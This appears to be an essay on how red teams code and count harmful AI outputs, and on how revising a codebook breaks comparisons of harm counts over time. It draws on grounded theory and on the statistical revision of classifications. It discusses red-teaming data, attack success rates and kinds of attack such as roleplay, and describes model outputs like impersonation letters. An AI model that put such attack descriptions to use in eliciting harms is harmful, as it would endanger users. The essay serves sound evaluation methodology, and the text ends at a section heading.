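# Codebook revision in AI red teaming and the comparability of harm counts

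## Red-team codebooks and what a harm count measures

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, trace it to military war-gaming, where a red team played the enemy against its own side's plans, and then to computer security, where testers simulate break-ins. In AI, the target is often a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, and the attack is often just a typed request, such as one for bomb-making instructions or an insult aimed at an ethnic group. The 2023 US executive order on AI, no longer in force, defined AI red teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, object that this definition doesn't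 specify which harms testers should look for, who should do the testing or how to document the results. A developer who only wants examples of failures to fix can work without those details, but anyone who wants to count failures and compare the counts needs them.

### From an attempt to a count

The basic record is the red-team attempt, which consists of one try at making an AI system behave harmfully and the system's response. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), OpenAI usually asks its outside testers to record the prompt and reply (or the whole conversation), the category or domain of the finding, a risk level on a scale such as low, medium or high, and notes on how they chose that level.

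The category in such a record is a code, a short label with a definition, which a coder assigns to an attempt based on the kind of harm it shows. If the system refused, the code is for the harm the tester was trying to elicit. A codebook is the list of codes in force, with their definitions, examples, and rules for what each code includes and excludes. Because teams change their codebooks, a careful team fixes the text on a given date and numbers it as a codebook version. A harm count is the number of attempts with a given code in a given dataset.

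Coders can write codes by reading attempts and naming the harms they find, or take them from an existing list, such as a published taxonomy or a company's usage policy. Many projects do both. In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026), a study of harms that may arise when people have an AI build their websites, three researchers started with 26 categories from earlier taxonomies and then adapted them to their own material.

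When a team logs 24 privacy violations in January, readers take the count as evidence of something larger, such as how readily the system gives away personal information when a determined user asks. Statisticians use the term estimand for the quantity in the world that a reported number should estimate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, base their criticism of red-team statistics on the distinction between a reported number and its estimand. They give the analogy of a drug trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Both figures may be accurate, but the comparison is still worthless because the two numbers estimate different things. The researchers grant that much red teaming does not try to estimate such a quantity, since a single transcript can prove that a failure is possible.

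### Choices that settle what a count means

Several decisions fix the estimand of a harm count before anyone touches the codebook's wording. Teams make some of them without noticing.

A harm count depends on the unit of analysis, meaning what the analyst counts as one. The unit may be a prompt, a response, a whole conversation, or a finding, which is a distinct weakness. Fifty conversations that exploit the same trick are fifty attempts but only one finding for the engineer who has to fix it. The choice of unit can greatly change how large an exercise appears. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports that more than 2,200 people attacked leading language models in 21 challenges at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, list 164,208 messages, 17,469 conversations, 6,384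 submissions and 2,702 accepted submissions. Any of these four figures could be reported as the number of "attacks".

The unit also determines how many tries go into one success. Red teamers often report an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the published rates give the share of *goals* achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. A goal is a harmful request, such as one for help with a phishing website, and studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal. One study they examine reported a rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival. The researchers had generated one response to each request for the rival, but 392 for their own method (8 responses under each of 49 model settings), from which they kept the one that a scoring model ranked highest. If a request has a 1 percent chance of drawing a harmful reply on any one try, the chance of at least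 one harmful reply in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 percent. Much of the gap could therefore come from the number of tries. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues used no attack method. They sampled 50 replies to each of 160 plain requests, at a setting that makes the model's output more random, and got at least one success on 83 percent of the requests.

Harm counts also depend on how many codes each attempt can receive. A reply that insults a named person and prints her home address shows two harms. Under single coding, the coder must pick one, so the codebook needs a rule for which harm to record, and the counts add up to the number of attempts. Under multiple coding, the attempt goes into both categories, and the counts add up to more than the number of attempts. The coders in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025),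 a study of ordinary chatbot conversations rather than red teaming, could attach several labels to one conversation. Multiple coding loses less information than single coding, but readers easily misread the totals.

The analyst also has to decide whether to count all attempts or only the successful ones. In a month-long public contest that the company Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute, red teamers made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and 62,000 succeeded, or about one in 29 (Gray Swan, 2025). A count of all attempts mostly reflects what the red teamers chose to try. A count of successes also depends on how the system behaves, but it still reflects the testers' choices, because an attack has to be tried to succeed. Some organizers report only the successes. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, gave as the headline result of its *Singapore AI Safety Red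 Teaming Challenge* that experts from nine Asian countries found over 1,000 successful prompts while testing four models for stereotypes about social groups. Readers cannot tell from that figure how many prompts the experts tried.

The last choice is the denominator, the number the analyst divides the count by to get a rate. The 2,702 accepted submissions at DEF CON are 42 percent of all submissions and 15 percent of all conversations. The organizers' slide has 45.39 percent, which would require a denominator of about 5,950 submissions. Perhaps they left out submissions that had not yet been judged, but that is a guess. Without a denominator, a high count may reflect more testing rather than a weaker system, and testers do not spread their effort evenly. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, some evaluators who were short of time kept returning to one risk area because harmful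 outputs were easy to get there.

An invented example shows how these choices interact. A team records 200 red-team attempts in its first round, each a single conversation, and 80 succeed. Version 1 of its codebook has four codes: harassment, dangerous instructions, privacy violation, and a residual code, "other", for anything the first three don't cover. The coder gives every attempt a main code for its most serious harm. Fifty attempts, 20 of them successful, also get a second code.

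| Code | All attempts, main code only | All attempts, every code | Successful attempts, main code only | Successful attempts, every code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 70 | 80 | 20 | 24 |
| Dangerous instructions | 60 | 70 | 16 | 20 |
| Privacy violation | 30 | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| Other | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 250 | 80 | 100 |

Privacy violation is the smallest category if the team counts all attempts by main code (30 of 200), but the largest if it counts only successful attempts (24 of 80). Including second codes raises these counts from 30 to 60 and from 24 to 36. The transcripts and the coder's judgments are the same in every case. The percentage also depends on the denominator. The 36 successful attempts with a privacy code are 18 percent of all attempts, 36 percent of all codes on successful attempts, 45 percent of successful attempts, and 60 percent of attempts with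 a privacy code. Each percentage is a legitimate answer to some question. The invented team publishes successful attempts by main code, so its first-round counts are 20, 16, 24 and 20.

### Anthropic's 2022 data

A real data set involves the same choices and shows how much remains uncertain even when researchers document them well. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 red-team attempts that 324 US crowdworkers made between November 2021 and June 2022. The targets were experimental Anthropic assistants in three sizes and four types, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Newer systems have long since replaced them all, so the counts are not evidence of how current models behave.

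The unit was a conversation, typically of one to four turns. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave the worker two chances to succeed. At the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately did not define "harmful" for the workers.

Only 1,000 of the attempts, about 3 percent, have tags, or codes, for the type of harm. Ganguli and colleagues drew 500 at random from the attempts on a 52-billion-parameter model that they had prompted to behave well, and 500 from those on a model of the same size that they had trained on human feedback. Three reviewers from the freelance platform Upwork read each transcript, and each could choose up to 2 of 20 tags, so one attempt could collect as many as six. To make the list of tags, the researchers consulted published taxonomies and companies' content moderation guidelines, and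 read the 100 most harmful conversations in their own data. Only 18 of the tags name a harm, since "Other" and "N/A - Invalid attempt" do not, according to *26 Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a catalogue from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

The tag counts describe an equal mixture of attacks on two models, so multiplying a tag's count by 39 would not give its frequency in the full data set. That data set has 17,739 attempts on the prompted model and 3,081 on the one trained with human feedback, and the reviewers saw roughly one in 35 of the first group and one in six of the second. Nobody tagged the attempts on the other ten models, which make up 47 percent of the data.

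Ganguli and colleagues reported the number of attacks and the number of successful attacks for each tag. The most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behavior (such as lying or cheating), and bullying and harassment. Among these five, non-violent unethical behavior had a relatively high success rate, and the researchers thought this might be because such attacks are subtle.

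The paper's agreement figures cover whether attacks succeeded, not what type of harm they involved. The measure is Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. On the five-point scale, the three reviewers and the original attacker reached 0.32. The figure rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating. They called this "poor to fair" agreement. They reported no agreement figure for the tags. Several tags plainly overlap, such as hate speech and bullying, and the published results don't show how many attempts three other reviewers would have put in a different category. Any count of successful attacks by tag is therefore uncertain about both which attacks succeeded and which tags they belong under.

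The counts also reflect who did the attacking. About 50 workers produced roughly 80 percent of the attempts. Because the platform rewarded speed, some of them filled in a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another, and each variation counted as a separate attempt. The data contain no attacks that asked for harmful computer code, though the models had trained partly on code. They also contain no roleplay attacks, in which the tester has the model play a malicious character, though the researchers had found such attacks in their own informal testing. A count of zero for such a harm means only that no worker tried to elicit it.

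"Other" was among the prevalent tags. Ganguli and colleagues took this as a sign that a fixed set of tags was unlikely to cover everything, and suggested combining an existing taxonomy with categories drawn from the data. They did not revise their own list. They tagged the sample after collecting the data and have left the data set as it was, so all of the counts at least use the same list of tags.

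Most teams that keep testing cannot work that way. Even with a fixed body of material, coders rarely get the list of codes right at the start. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* refined, merged and added codes over three rounds. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* added codes during reading, then merged some and dropped others that were never observed. Both studies could finish their codebooks before reporting results, but a red team that tests one model release after another has to publish counts while new kinds of failure are still appearing.

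In the invented example, 20 of the 80 successful attempts are coded "other". Suppose a coder compares new cases with those 20 (a method called constant comparison), sees that several show the same harm, writes a dated memo giving the reason, and adds a code for it in version 2. In the next round, the count for "other" will probably fall even if the testers try the same things and the system responds exactly as before. The team's chart will still show "other" as a single line, although the first point was counted with version 1 and the second with version 2.

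## How constant comparison and memos change a codebook

Researchers used constant comparison for decades before anyone red-teamed a language model. The sociologist Barney Glaser developed it with Anselm Strauss while they were studying how hospital staff treat dying patients. Glaser set out the steps in *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis* (1965), which he and Strauss reprinted as a chapter of *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967). Most writing on sociological method at the time explained how to collect accurate facts and test theories against them. Glaser and Strauss wanted to explain how a researcher arrives at a theory, and they proposed developing it from the data, an approach they called grounded theory.

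Glaser's method of constant comparison combines parts of two approaches he saw among researchers. Some coded all their notes and then analyzed the codes to test a hypothesis, so their categories had to stay fixed. Others did little explicit coding and kept redesigning their categories as they reread their notes for ideas. In constant comparison, the analyst codes explicitly but changes the categories along the way. Glaser warned that the method could suggest hypotheses but could not also test them, and he left testing to later, usually quantitative, work. A red team that revises its codes by constant comparison and also publishes harm counts wants to use the same data both to suggest hypotheses and to test them.

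### Glaser's four stages

The analyst gives each incident, a small piece of the data such as one remark by a nurse, as many codes as fit. Glaser's basic rule is to compare an incident with earlier incidents in a category before coding it under that category. His running example is "social loss", a code for remarks in which nurses weighed how great a loss a patient's death would be to the family, an employer or society ("He was so young"). Comparing these remarks showed him that nurses saw some deaths as a greater loss than others, and that patients whose deaths seemed a great loss tended to get better care. Glaser found that after three or four incidents under one code, the analyst's ideas about the category start to interfere with coding the next one, so his second rule is to stop coding then and write a memo.

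In the next stage, which Glaser called integrating categories and their properties, the analyst compares each new incident with what they learned from earlier ones. Once Glaser knew that nurses revised their estimate of social loss as they learned more about a patient, he checked each new remark against that finding instead of every earlier remark. In a codebook, the written definition serves this purpose. It saves the coder from rereading old cases, but it can hide differences between them.

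Glaser called the third stage delimiting the theory. Changes become rarer, and the analyst merges categories that have something in common. For example, nurses gave several reasons why a patient was better off dead, and Glaser grouped them all as "loss rationales". Some categories also become saturated, meaning that new incidents no longer add to the analyst's understanding. From then on, the analyst codes an incident in that category only if it shows something new. Glaser had established that nurses judged social loss mainly by age, so he stopped coding remarks that only confirmed this. He did code the case of an 85-year-old woman whose death the nurses considered a great loss because of her "wonderful personality".

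In the fourth stage, writing, the analyst gathers the memos on each category and turns them into the sections of a paper. A red team would use the same memos to write the definitions and examples in its next codebook.

Two of Glaser's shortcuts make the resulting codes unsuitable for counting. The first is to skip incidents under a saturated category, which makes the number of coded incidents a poor measure of how often the thing happened. The second applies when a new category appears after hundreds of pages of coding. In a large study, Glaser advised using the category from that point on without recoding the earlier pages. The analyst needs to return to them only if the category matters to the theory and fails to saturate. Otherwise, the category has no cases from the early pages, even if those pages contain some. Glaser added in an endnote that an analyst who also wants to count incidents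 has to code every one.

### Five attempts that do not fit

For example, after the first round, the invented team's testers make a few trial attempts that the team will not count in either round. The coder sorts them using version 1 of the codebook and has trouble with five of the successful ones.

In the first, a tester asks for a note to a neighbor, and the system writes a polite one implying that something may happen to his car if he keeps parking in the same place. The coder considers the code for harassment, but version 1 defines it as language that insults or demeans a person or group, and the note does neither. She finds a similar threat from the first round that she had coded "other". She sees no reason to separate threats from insults, since both are ways of abusing a person, so she redefines harassment to include threats.

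Another tester pastes in a woman's shopping list and asks whether she is pregnant. The system says that she probably is. Version 1 defines a privacy violation as a reply that reveals personal information about an identifiable person, and this reply arguably qualifies. But in most of the 24 successful first-round attempts under that code, the system gave out a recorded fact, such as an address, whereas here it made an inference. The coder decides to split the code rather than stretch the definition to cover both.

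In the next two attempts, the system writes a letter posing as a bank that asks a customer to confirm a password, and a message posing as a grandson who needs money. Version 1 has only "other" for these. Several first-round attempts under "other" look similar, so the coder tries out two new codes, one for posing as an organization and one for posing as a person. Then she imagines a letter signed by a named bank manager and can't tell which code it belongs under. *Remodeling Grounded Theory* (Glaser and Holton, 2004) lists comparing concepts with each other as a separate step, alongside comparing incidents with incidents and concepts with incidents. When the coder compares her two trial codes, she finds no difference she can use, so she merges them into one called impersonation. No one has counted with the trial codes yet, so the merger affects no published figure.

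In the last attempt, the system wrongly tells a tester that it is safe to mix two cleaning products. This reply fits the definition of the code "dangerous instructions", which is content that could lead someone to injure themselves or others. In the first round, however, the coder put a similar reply under "other" because it contained no instructions. She had gone by the code's name and forgotten its definition. She now renames the code "dangerous information" and leaves the definition alone. The code formally covers the same replies as before, but the new name will lead her to put the next reply of this kind under it instead of under "other".

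Version 2 therefore has six codes: harassment, dangerous information, personal data disclosure, sensitive inference, impersonation and other.

### What a memo records

The coder's memo on the shopping list might read:

> 4 March. Privacy violation, version 1. In a new attempt, the system infers a pregnancy from a shopping list. I compared it with the first-round attempts under this code. Most give out a fact that was on record somewhere, but a few are guesses like this one, and I hadn't noticed the difference. Deleting a record might stop the system from giving out an address, but it wouldn't stop a guess. I'm splitting the code into "personal data disclosure", for facts that were on record, and "sensitive inference", for anything the system worked out. I'm not sure where a guess that happens to match a record belongs, so I'll code it as disclosure for now. I have not gone back over the first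 round.

Glaser wanted memos mainly for thinking. He told analysts to take as long as they needed and to follow an idea as far as the data would support it. Glaser and Holton hold that an analyst who skips memos and goes straight from coding to writing is not doing grounded theory. The University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions about thematic analysis*, a guide to another method of qualitative analysis, describes a more clerical kind of memo, which G. R. Gibbs recommended in a 2007 textbook. These coding memos record the name of the code, who coded it, its definition, and further notes, including any changes. A red team needs both kinds in one document so that later readers can see which rule was in force and how the coder understood it.

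Suppose that a year later someone wants to know what the first-round count of 24 privacy violations included. A saved copy of version 1 gives the definition, but "reveals personal information" does not settle whether a guess qualifies. The 24 transcripts show that the coder included some guesses, but not whether she did so on purpose. The memo records that she hadn't noticed the difference between guesses and disclosures, so the first-round count does not reflect a decision to group them together. She may also have coded other guesses as "other". Without the memo, the only evidence of her intent would be her recollection.

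Glaser wrote that a coder can often compare a new incident with earlier ones from memory. That is reasonable for a researcher working alone on a book. On a red team, the person who coded the first round may have left by the third, and their replacement inherits the definitions but not the cases the first coder had in mind when applying them.

Memos are limited as evidence because a coder can only write down what she notices. If her idea of harassment gradually gets stricter over several months, she probably won't write a memo about it, and someone reading the file will see no sign of the change.

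### Letting the codes choose the next tests

Constant comparison affects the data as well as the codes. In theoretical sampling, as Glaser and Holton describe it, the analyst collects, codes and analyzes data at the same time, and uses the emerging codes to decide what to collect next, from which group, and for what theoretical purpose. The analyst can't plan data collection beyond the first few decisions, because each later choice depends on what the analyst found in the last batch.

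The invented coder has just created a code for impersonation and doesn't know its limits. She asks the testers to have the system pose as doctors, police officers and relatives, and to try it in other languages. This is a good way to find out what the code should cover, but it also means the next round will contain more attempts at impersonation, and probably more successes, even if the system has not changed. If the team then reports that impersonation is rising, the increase will mostly reflect the extra attempts.

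Saturation creates the opposite problem. If the team decides that it understands harassment well enough and moves the testers to something else, the harassment count will drop because few testers are still trying to elicit it. Neither effect matters to a grounded theorist, who samples to develop categories, not to estimate a rate. A team that needs a trend can mark the attempts that the coder requested and exclude them.

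Many red teamers already work in a similar way without using the term. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, and 20 of them treated red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. The other two treated it as classification, in which an evaluator checks replies against harm labels fixed beforehand. The first group judged their work partly by attack success rate, even though the search itself determines which prompts are counted in the denominator.

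### How three studies revised their codebooks

Textbook accounts can make codebook revision look tidier than it is, so this section looks at what researchers report doing in three studies. Two of the studies coded interviews with red teamers, and the third coded the text of a wiki. None of them coded red-team attempts, so their codes do not produce harm counts, but the researchers faced the same question of what to do with material coded before a change.

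In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, most of them in public and many for fun, for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023). They let early results shape later data collection. After the first interview, they began asking participants to demonstrate an attack live, because concrete examples made the interviews more productive. They stopped at 28 partly because new interviews were adding little to their categories.

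The coding took four rounds. Two of the researchers read and tagged three interviews together. They invited one of those interviewees to join them as a coder because they valued his knowledge of some of the social questions. The three of them divided up ten more interviews and tagged them separately. Next they tagged two together, discussed their differences and wrote descriptions for many of the tags, having already tagged 15 of the 28 interviews. Inie tagged the last 13 alone.

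Inie and colleagues ended up with 265 tags on more than 2,000 passages, and they admit that the tags were messy and overlapped. They grouped the tags into 16 categories, leaving more than 40 uncategorized. "Privacy" was left uncategorized, although "information leaks" went into a category called "concerns". Further analysis led to the published taxonomy of 12 strategies and 35 techniques for attacking models. The researchers returned to the interviews while settling the final categories, but they do not report recoding the early interviews with the later descriptions.

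Alvarado Garcia and colleagues split the 22 interviews between two coders. Each coder first coded a few interviews alone and drafted a codebook. They compared the two codebooks, discussed the discrepancies and merged them into one for the remaining transcripts. As they continued coding, they refined definitions and discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed, ending with 47 sub-codes under 21 parent codes. They went back to earlier transcripts "when necessary to ensure consistency", which implies some recoding but doesn't specify how much. That is adequate for a study that reports themes, but someone relying on the count of a particular sub-code would want to know which transcripts the coders had reopened.

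The best-documented codebook revision comes from outside red teaming. *Red Flags and Cherry Picking* (Chen, Leitch et al., 2026) examines a wiki page where incels, members of a violently misogynistic online movement, cite scientific research to support their beliefs. The page has 578 citations, and the researchers compared its account of each source with the source itself. The lead author wrote version 1.0 of the codebook while coding the wiki's first main section. One of its nine fields recorded the type of distortion, with six options: accurate, cherry-picking, overgeneralization, context stripping, loaded language and statistical manipulation.

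Eight coders then tried version 1.0 on a short section with four citations and discussed the problems by email. One problem was that a passage could state a finding correctly and still mislead, so in version 2.0 the team moved accuracy from the list of distortions to a separate field with three levels. The team also added types of distortion, including fabrication and the misreading of correlations, and graded the flaws in the cited studies by severity. It added fields for section titles and for limitations stated in the wiki.

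Separating accuracy from distortion let the coders record, in the final results, 32 cases of context stripping in passages they rated accurate. Version 1.0 listed "accurate" and "context stripping" as alternatives, so a coder who picked one label for such a passage would have had to leave out the other.

The team applied version 2.0 to the rest of the wiki without recoding the pilot section. The lead author later realized that both the pilot section and the section used to write version 1.0 needed recoding. Chen and colleagues report this but do not clearly say that anyone recoded them. The two sections contain 82 of the 578 citations, about one in seven. If their old codes were kept, the published totals combine counts made under two sets of rules.

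The team numbered its versions and wrote down its reasons, but the results also contain labels that appear neither in version 1.0 nor in the list of revisions, such as exaggeration, deterministic framing and mischaracterization. Perhaps coders added them during the month of coding, or the list gives only the major changes. These labels are rare, but if one coder used "exaggeration" for passages that another would have called overgeneralization, the count of overgeneralization is slightly too low, by an unknown amount.

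### The dispute over counting codes

Some qualitative researchers would say that these gaps matter only because people insist on counting. Glaser designed his method to allow vagueness and flexibility, and he said it would not guarantee that two analysts working separately on the same data would reach the same results. Almost forty years later, Glaser and Holton went further, arguing that grounded theory produces concepts that hold apart from any particular time, place or group of people, so the worry about accurate description that troubles other qualitative methods is irrelevant to it. They also insisted that analysts do their own coding, because coding is how they get ideas. On that view, analysts who hand transcripts to hired coders miss the most useful part of the work.

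The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke reach a similar position through reflexive thematic analysis, a method they developed in which a researcher builds themes out of codes and treats personal judgment as a resource. *One size fits all?* rejects codebooks, agreement scores and theme frequencies for this kind of work. The University of Auckland's guide to their approach gives the reasons. How often something comes up does not show how important it is. Interviews also vary, so if 12 of 20 men in a study mention a view, the other eight may hold it too but not have talked about it. In a survey, everyone answers the same question from the same options, so comparing proportions makes sense. Braun and Clarke think agreement between coders shows that they have had the same training, not that their coding is accurate, because on their view no single accurate coding exists.

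Researchers who measure coding reliability assume the opposite, that a coder can be right or wrong about what the data contain. They fix a codebook early, have several people apply it independently and calculate how much they agree. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two coders and is related to the measure used on Anthropic's 2022 data. A kappa above 0.80 counts as very good, and Anthropic's reviewers reached at most 0.55 on the related measure.

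Between these positions, Braun and Clarke place a group of "codebook" methods, which use a structured list of codes but usually don't measure agreement. One of these methods came out of British social policy research in the 1980s. Braun and Clarke see the group as something of a compromise, but accept that it works well for applied research, where the team knows in advance what information it needs, has a deadline, and has to share the coding among several people, some of whom may be new to it. A corporate red team works in similar conditions, more so than a sociologist writing a book about hospitals.

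The argument about silence is the most damaging one for harm counts. Open-ended red teaming resembles an interview study, since testers pursue whatever looks promising, and a zero in their log is as hard to interpret as the silence of those eight men. The objection is much weaker when a team runs the same prompts on two models, because that resembles a survey. The point about frequency and importance also holds. One reply with usable instructions for a weapon matters more than forty insults, so a table of counts needs a separate measure of severity.

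Even if Braun and Clarke are right that a high kappa only proves shared training, shared training is what comparing two counts requires. If the coders in both rounds would file a guessed pregnancy under the same code, the counts can be compared despite any philosophical objections to the code. High agreement does not show that a codebook names the harms that matter, though, and a team that simplifies its definitions to raise its kappa may end up with codes that are easy to apply but not worth counting. Braun and Clarke complain that codebooks often lead to superficial codes for this reason.

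The two sides would publish different things. A team that accepts Glaser's or Braun and Clarke's reasoning would release its codes, its memos and a good selection of transcripts, and would describe how common something was in words, if at all. Inie and colleagues mostly did this. They argued that a technique used by one person is still a way of attacking a model, and they defined their frequency terms: "most" meant more than 14 of the 28 participants, "many" or "several" meant 7 to 13, "some" 4 to 6, and "few" 2 or 3. They did give exact counts for the names participants used for the activity, reporting, for instance, that six said "prompt engineering" and four "red teaming". A team on the other side would code every attempt, including those that add nothing new. It would have a second person code a sample, and it would publish the agreement for each code next to its count and the codebook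 version number.

A red team that has to publish counts cannot adopt Glaser's method whole, but it can revise the codebook and code at different times. Between rounds, the coder freely compares cases, writes memos and rewrites definitions. During a round, the codebook stays fixed and everyone codes everything with it. The drawback is that a new kind of failure stays under "other" until the round ends, but the team can report a serious one to the engineers at once and give it a code later. The invented team settles version 2 before the second round begins. When a tester then gets the system to do something that none of the six codes covers, the coder marks it "other", writes a memo and carries on.

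## What splitting, merging, renaming and redefining codes do to the counts

Between its first and second rounds, the invented team widened its code for harassment, renamed the one for dangerous instructions, split the one for privacy violation in two and added one for impersonation. Depending on the change, the team can calculate what a first-round count would have been under the new rules, can only give a range, or can't use the count until someone rereads the transcripts.

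National statistical offices face the same problem when they revise the lists they use to sort businesses, jobs and products. The Generic Statistical Information Model (GSIM), a reference framework these offices share, separates virtual changes, which alter only the name or number of a category, from real changes, which alter what it covers. Assoumou Ndong (2023), in *Generic Statistical Information Model*, showed a UN expert committee how these types apply to the latest revision of ISIC, the UN's list of economic activities. Only real changes should break a time series. *Revision of NACE classification*, a Croatian Bureau of Statistics note on the EU's list of economic activities, therefore goes a little too far when it warns that any revision leads to breaks, especially if it changes the structure of the list.

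The table matches GSIM's terms to the changes a red team makes to its codes. Each attempt is assumed to have one code unless the table lists several.

| Change to the codebook | GSIM term | What the old counts give under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a code, same meaning | Name change | The exact count |
| Merge whole codes | Merger or take-over | The exact count; only a range if attempts can have several codes |
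| Split a code | Breakdown or split off | The exact total of the parts; a range for each part |
| Add a code | Creation, but usually split off | A range, if the team knows which old codes held the cases |
| Move a boundary between two codes | Transfer | The exact total of the pair; a range for each code |
| Redefine without renaming | Any real change | A minimum if the code only widened, a maximum if it only narrowed, otherwise almost nothing |
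| Allow several codes per attempt | None | A minimum for each code |

Most of these answers follow from one formula. Hulliger (1998), in *Linking of Classifications by Linear Mappings*, treats a revision as a grid of weights, with a row for each old category and a column for each new one. For any new code,

new count = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + wₖnₖ

where n₁ to nₖ are the counts of the k old codes, and each w is the share of that old code's attempts that belong under the new one. In a rename or a merge, every weight is 0 or 1, so the conversion is exact. When one old code feeds several new ones, its weights are fractions that add up to 1, and the old counts don't reveal them. The new count is then at least the sum of the old codes that go into it whole, and at most the sum of all the old codes that could have contributed anything.

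### Renames and merges

ISIC's fifth revision renamed the class "Construction of buildings" to "Construction of residential and non-residential buildings" but kept its scope, so a statistician can join the old and new series without adjustment.

A red team can do the same only if its coders were following the definition. The small invented team's coder had been going partly by the name, so renaming the code "dangerous information" will move some replies out of "other", even though GSIM would class the change as virtual. To find out how many, she would have to reread the first-round "other" transcripts.

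If each attempt has only one code, the count for a merged code is the sum of the old counts. Suppose a team has 60 attempts coded as insults and 50 coded as threats. The merged code then has 110. If attempts can have several codes and 15 have both of these, the merged code has 60 + 50 − 15 = 95, because each of the 15 is in both old counts. A reader who has only the published 60 and 50 can tell that the merged count is between 60, if every threat was also coded as an insult, and 110, if none was. If the team has kept the list of codes for each attempt, it can count the overlap without opening a transcript.

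Harm counts often overlap because one article or incident can involve several types of harm. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and coded more than one type of harm in about 80 percent of the articles. Early on, they merged the codes "physical harm" and "physical injury". Adding the two old counts to get the merged count would have counted twice any article that used both terms. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, a language model rates reported incidents on 13 categories of harm. The same incident can count in more than one category, so adding the counts for two categories doesn't give the number of incidents.

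Readers can easily miss a merge if the merged code keeps one of the old names. *An AI-Powered Research Assistant in the Lab* (2025), a guide to classifying text with language models, ends by revising a list of people's goals so that Education and Learning absorbs Language Learning. GSIM's term for this is a take-over. The count for Education and Learning would jump at the revision, with no change in the label to explain it.

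Some projects now have a model merge categories. In *PROBE* (2026), which sorts software bugs by type of programming mistake, Claude Opus 5 reviews each category that falls below a minimum size and either merges it into another or keeps it as a distinct kind of mistake. A merge moves the bugs to the surviving category without reclassifying them, so the new count is exactly the sum of the old ones. But the model may also rewrite the surviving category's definition, and reclassifying the bugs under the new definition might not put them all there.

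If counts can be converted exactly in one direction between two codebook versions, converting in the other direction usually gives only a range. A team that merges insults and threats in version 2 can restate its old counts in the new terms, but it can't restate the new counts exactly in the old terms, because that would mean splitting the merged code.

### Splits and new codes

The small team split its 24 privacy violations into personal data disclosure and sensitive inference. If each one fits exactly one of the new codes, the two counts add up to 24, and either could be anything from 0 to 24. According to the coder's notes, most of the 24 were disclosures, so there were at least 13 disclosures and at most 11 inferences. But she may have put some sensitive inferences under "other", which has 20 attempts, so the maximum for sensitive inference is 31 (11 + 20).

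To get an actual figure, the team needs the weights. Hulliger points out that they come from data that someone has coded with both the old and new categories for at least one period. In his illustrative examples, he gives each successor of a split category an equal share, though he notes that the right weights depend on the analysis. His real case, the Swiss cantons, shows how far off equal shares can be. At the start of 1979, 64,800 residents of the canton of Berne became the new canton of Jura, while 908,300 stayed in Berne. Jura's weight is therefore about 7 percent, whereas equal shares would have given it about 487,000 people.

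A team that splits a code can keep reporting the combined count instead of estimating the parts. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes a scheme for monitoring AI advice to professionals such as doctors and lenders. Whenever a category changes, the codebook records which earlier category its data belonged to. In the paper's example, the category for AI advice that appeals to credit risk data turns out to mix appeals to regulatory guidance with appeals to a lender's internal assumptions. Tempest-Walters splits it and lists the old category as the parent of both new ones, so analysts can still count old and new records together under the parent. He has not yet tried the scheme over several versions. It also requires each new category to have a single parent, but red-team codes often have more than one.

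A new code usually needs a conversion even though it had no old count, because its cases nearly always had a code before. Hulliger makes this point about the international classification of occupations, whose 1988 version contained 32 items with no identifiable predecessor in the 1968 version. He argues that anyone in one of those occupations could still have been classified under the old list, so in practice nobody ever observes a pure birth, meaning a code whose cases had no earlier code. Assoumou Ndong found no pure deletions in the ISIC revision and only one creation, a class for social network sites, which was treated as new because linking it to a particular old class would have been too difficult.

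New categories often come out of a residual category. In ISIC, coffee and tea processing moved out of "Manufacture of other food products n.e.c." (not elsewhere classified) to become its own class. A United Nations document on New Zealand's classifications lists splitting residual categories among the purposes of a minor review. The small team's impersonation code also came out of a residual category, "other", so its first-round count is between 0 and 20 if all the impersonation cases were among the 20 attempts coded "other". This range depends on the one for sensitive inference, because the same attempt cannot count toward both codes.

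A count of zero is exact only when the harm was impossible. For example, if the system could not generate images in the first round, the first-round count of harmful images is 0 under any codebook.

The MIT tracker's design avoids part of this problem. It began with ten categories and later added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The model rates every incident on every category, so a new category does not have to take incidents from the others, as it would if each incident received only one code. The model still has to process the older reports again to rate them on the new category.

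### Redefinitions and moved boundaries

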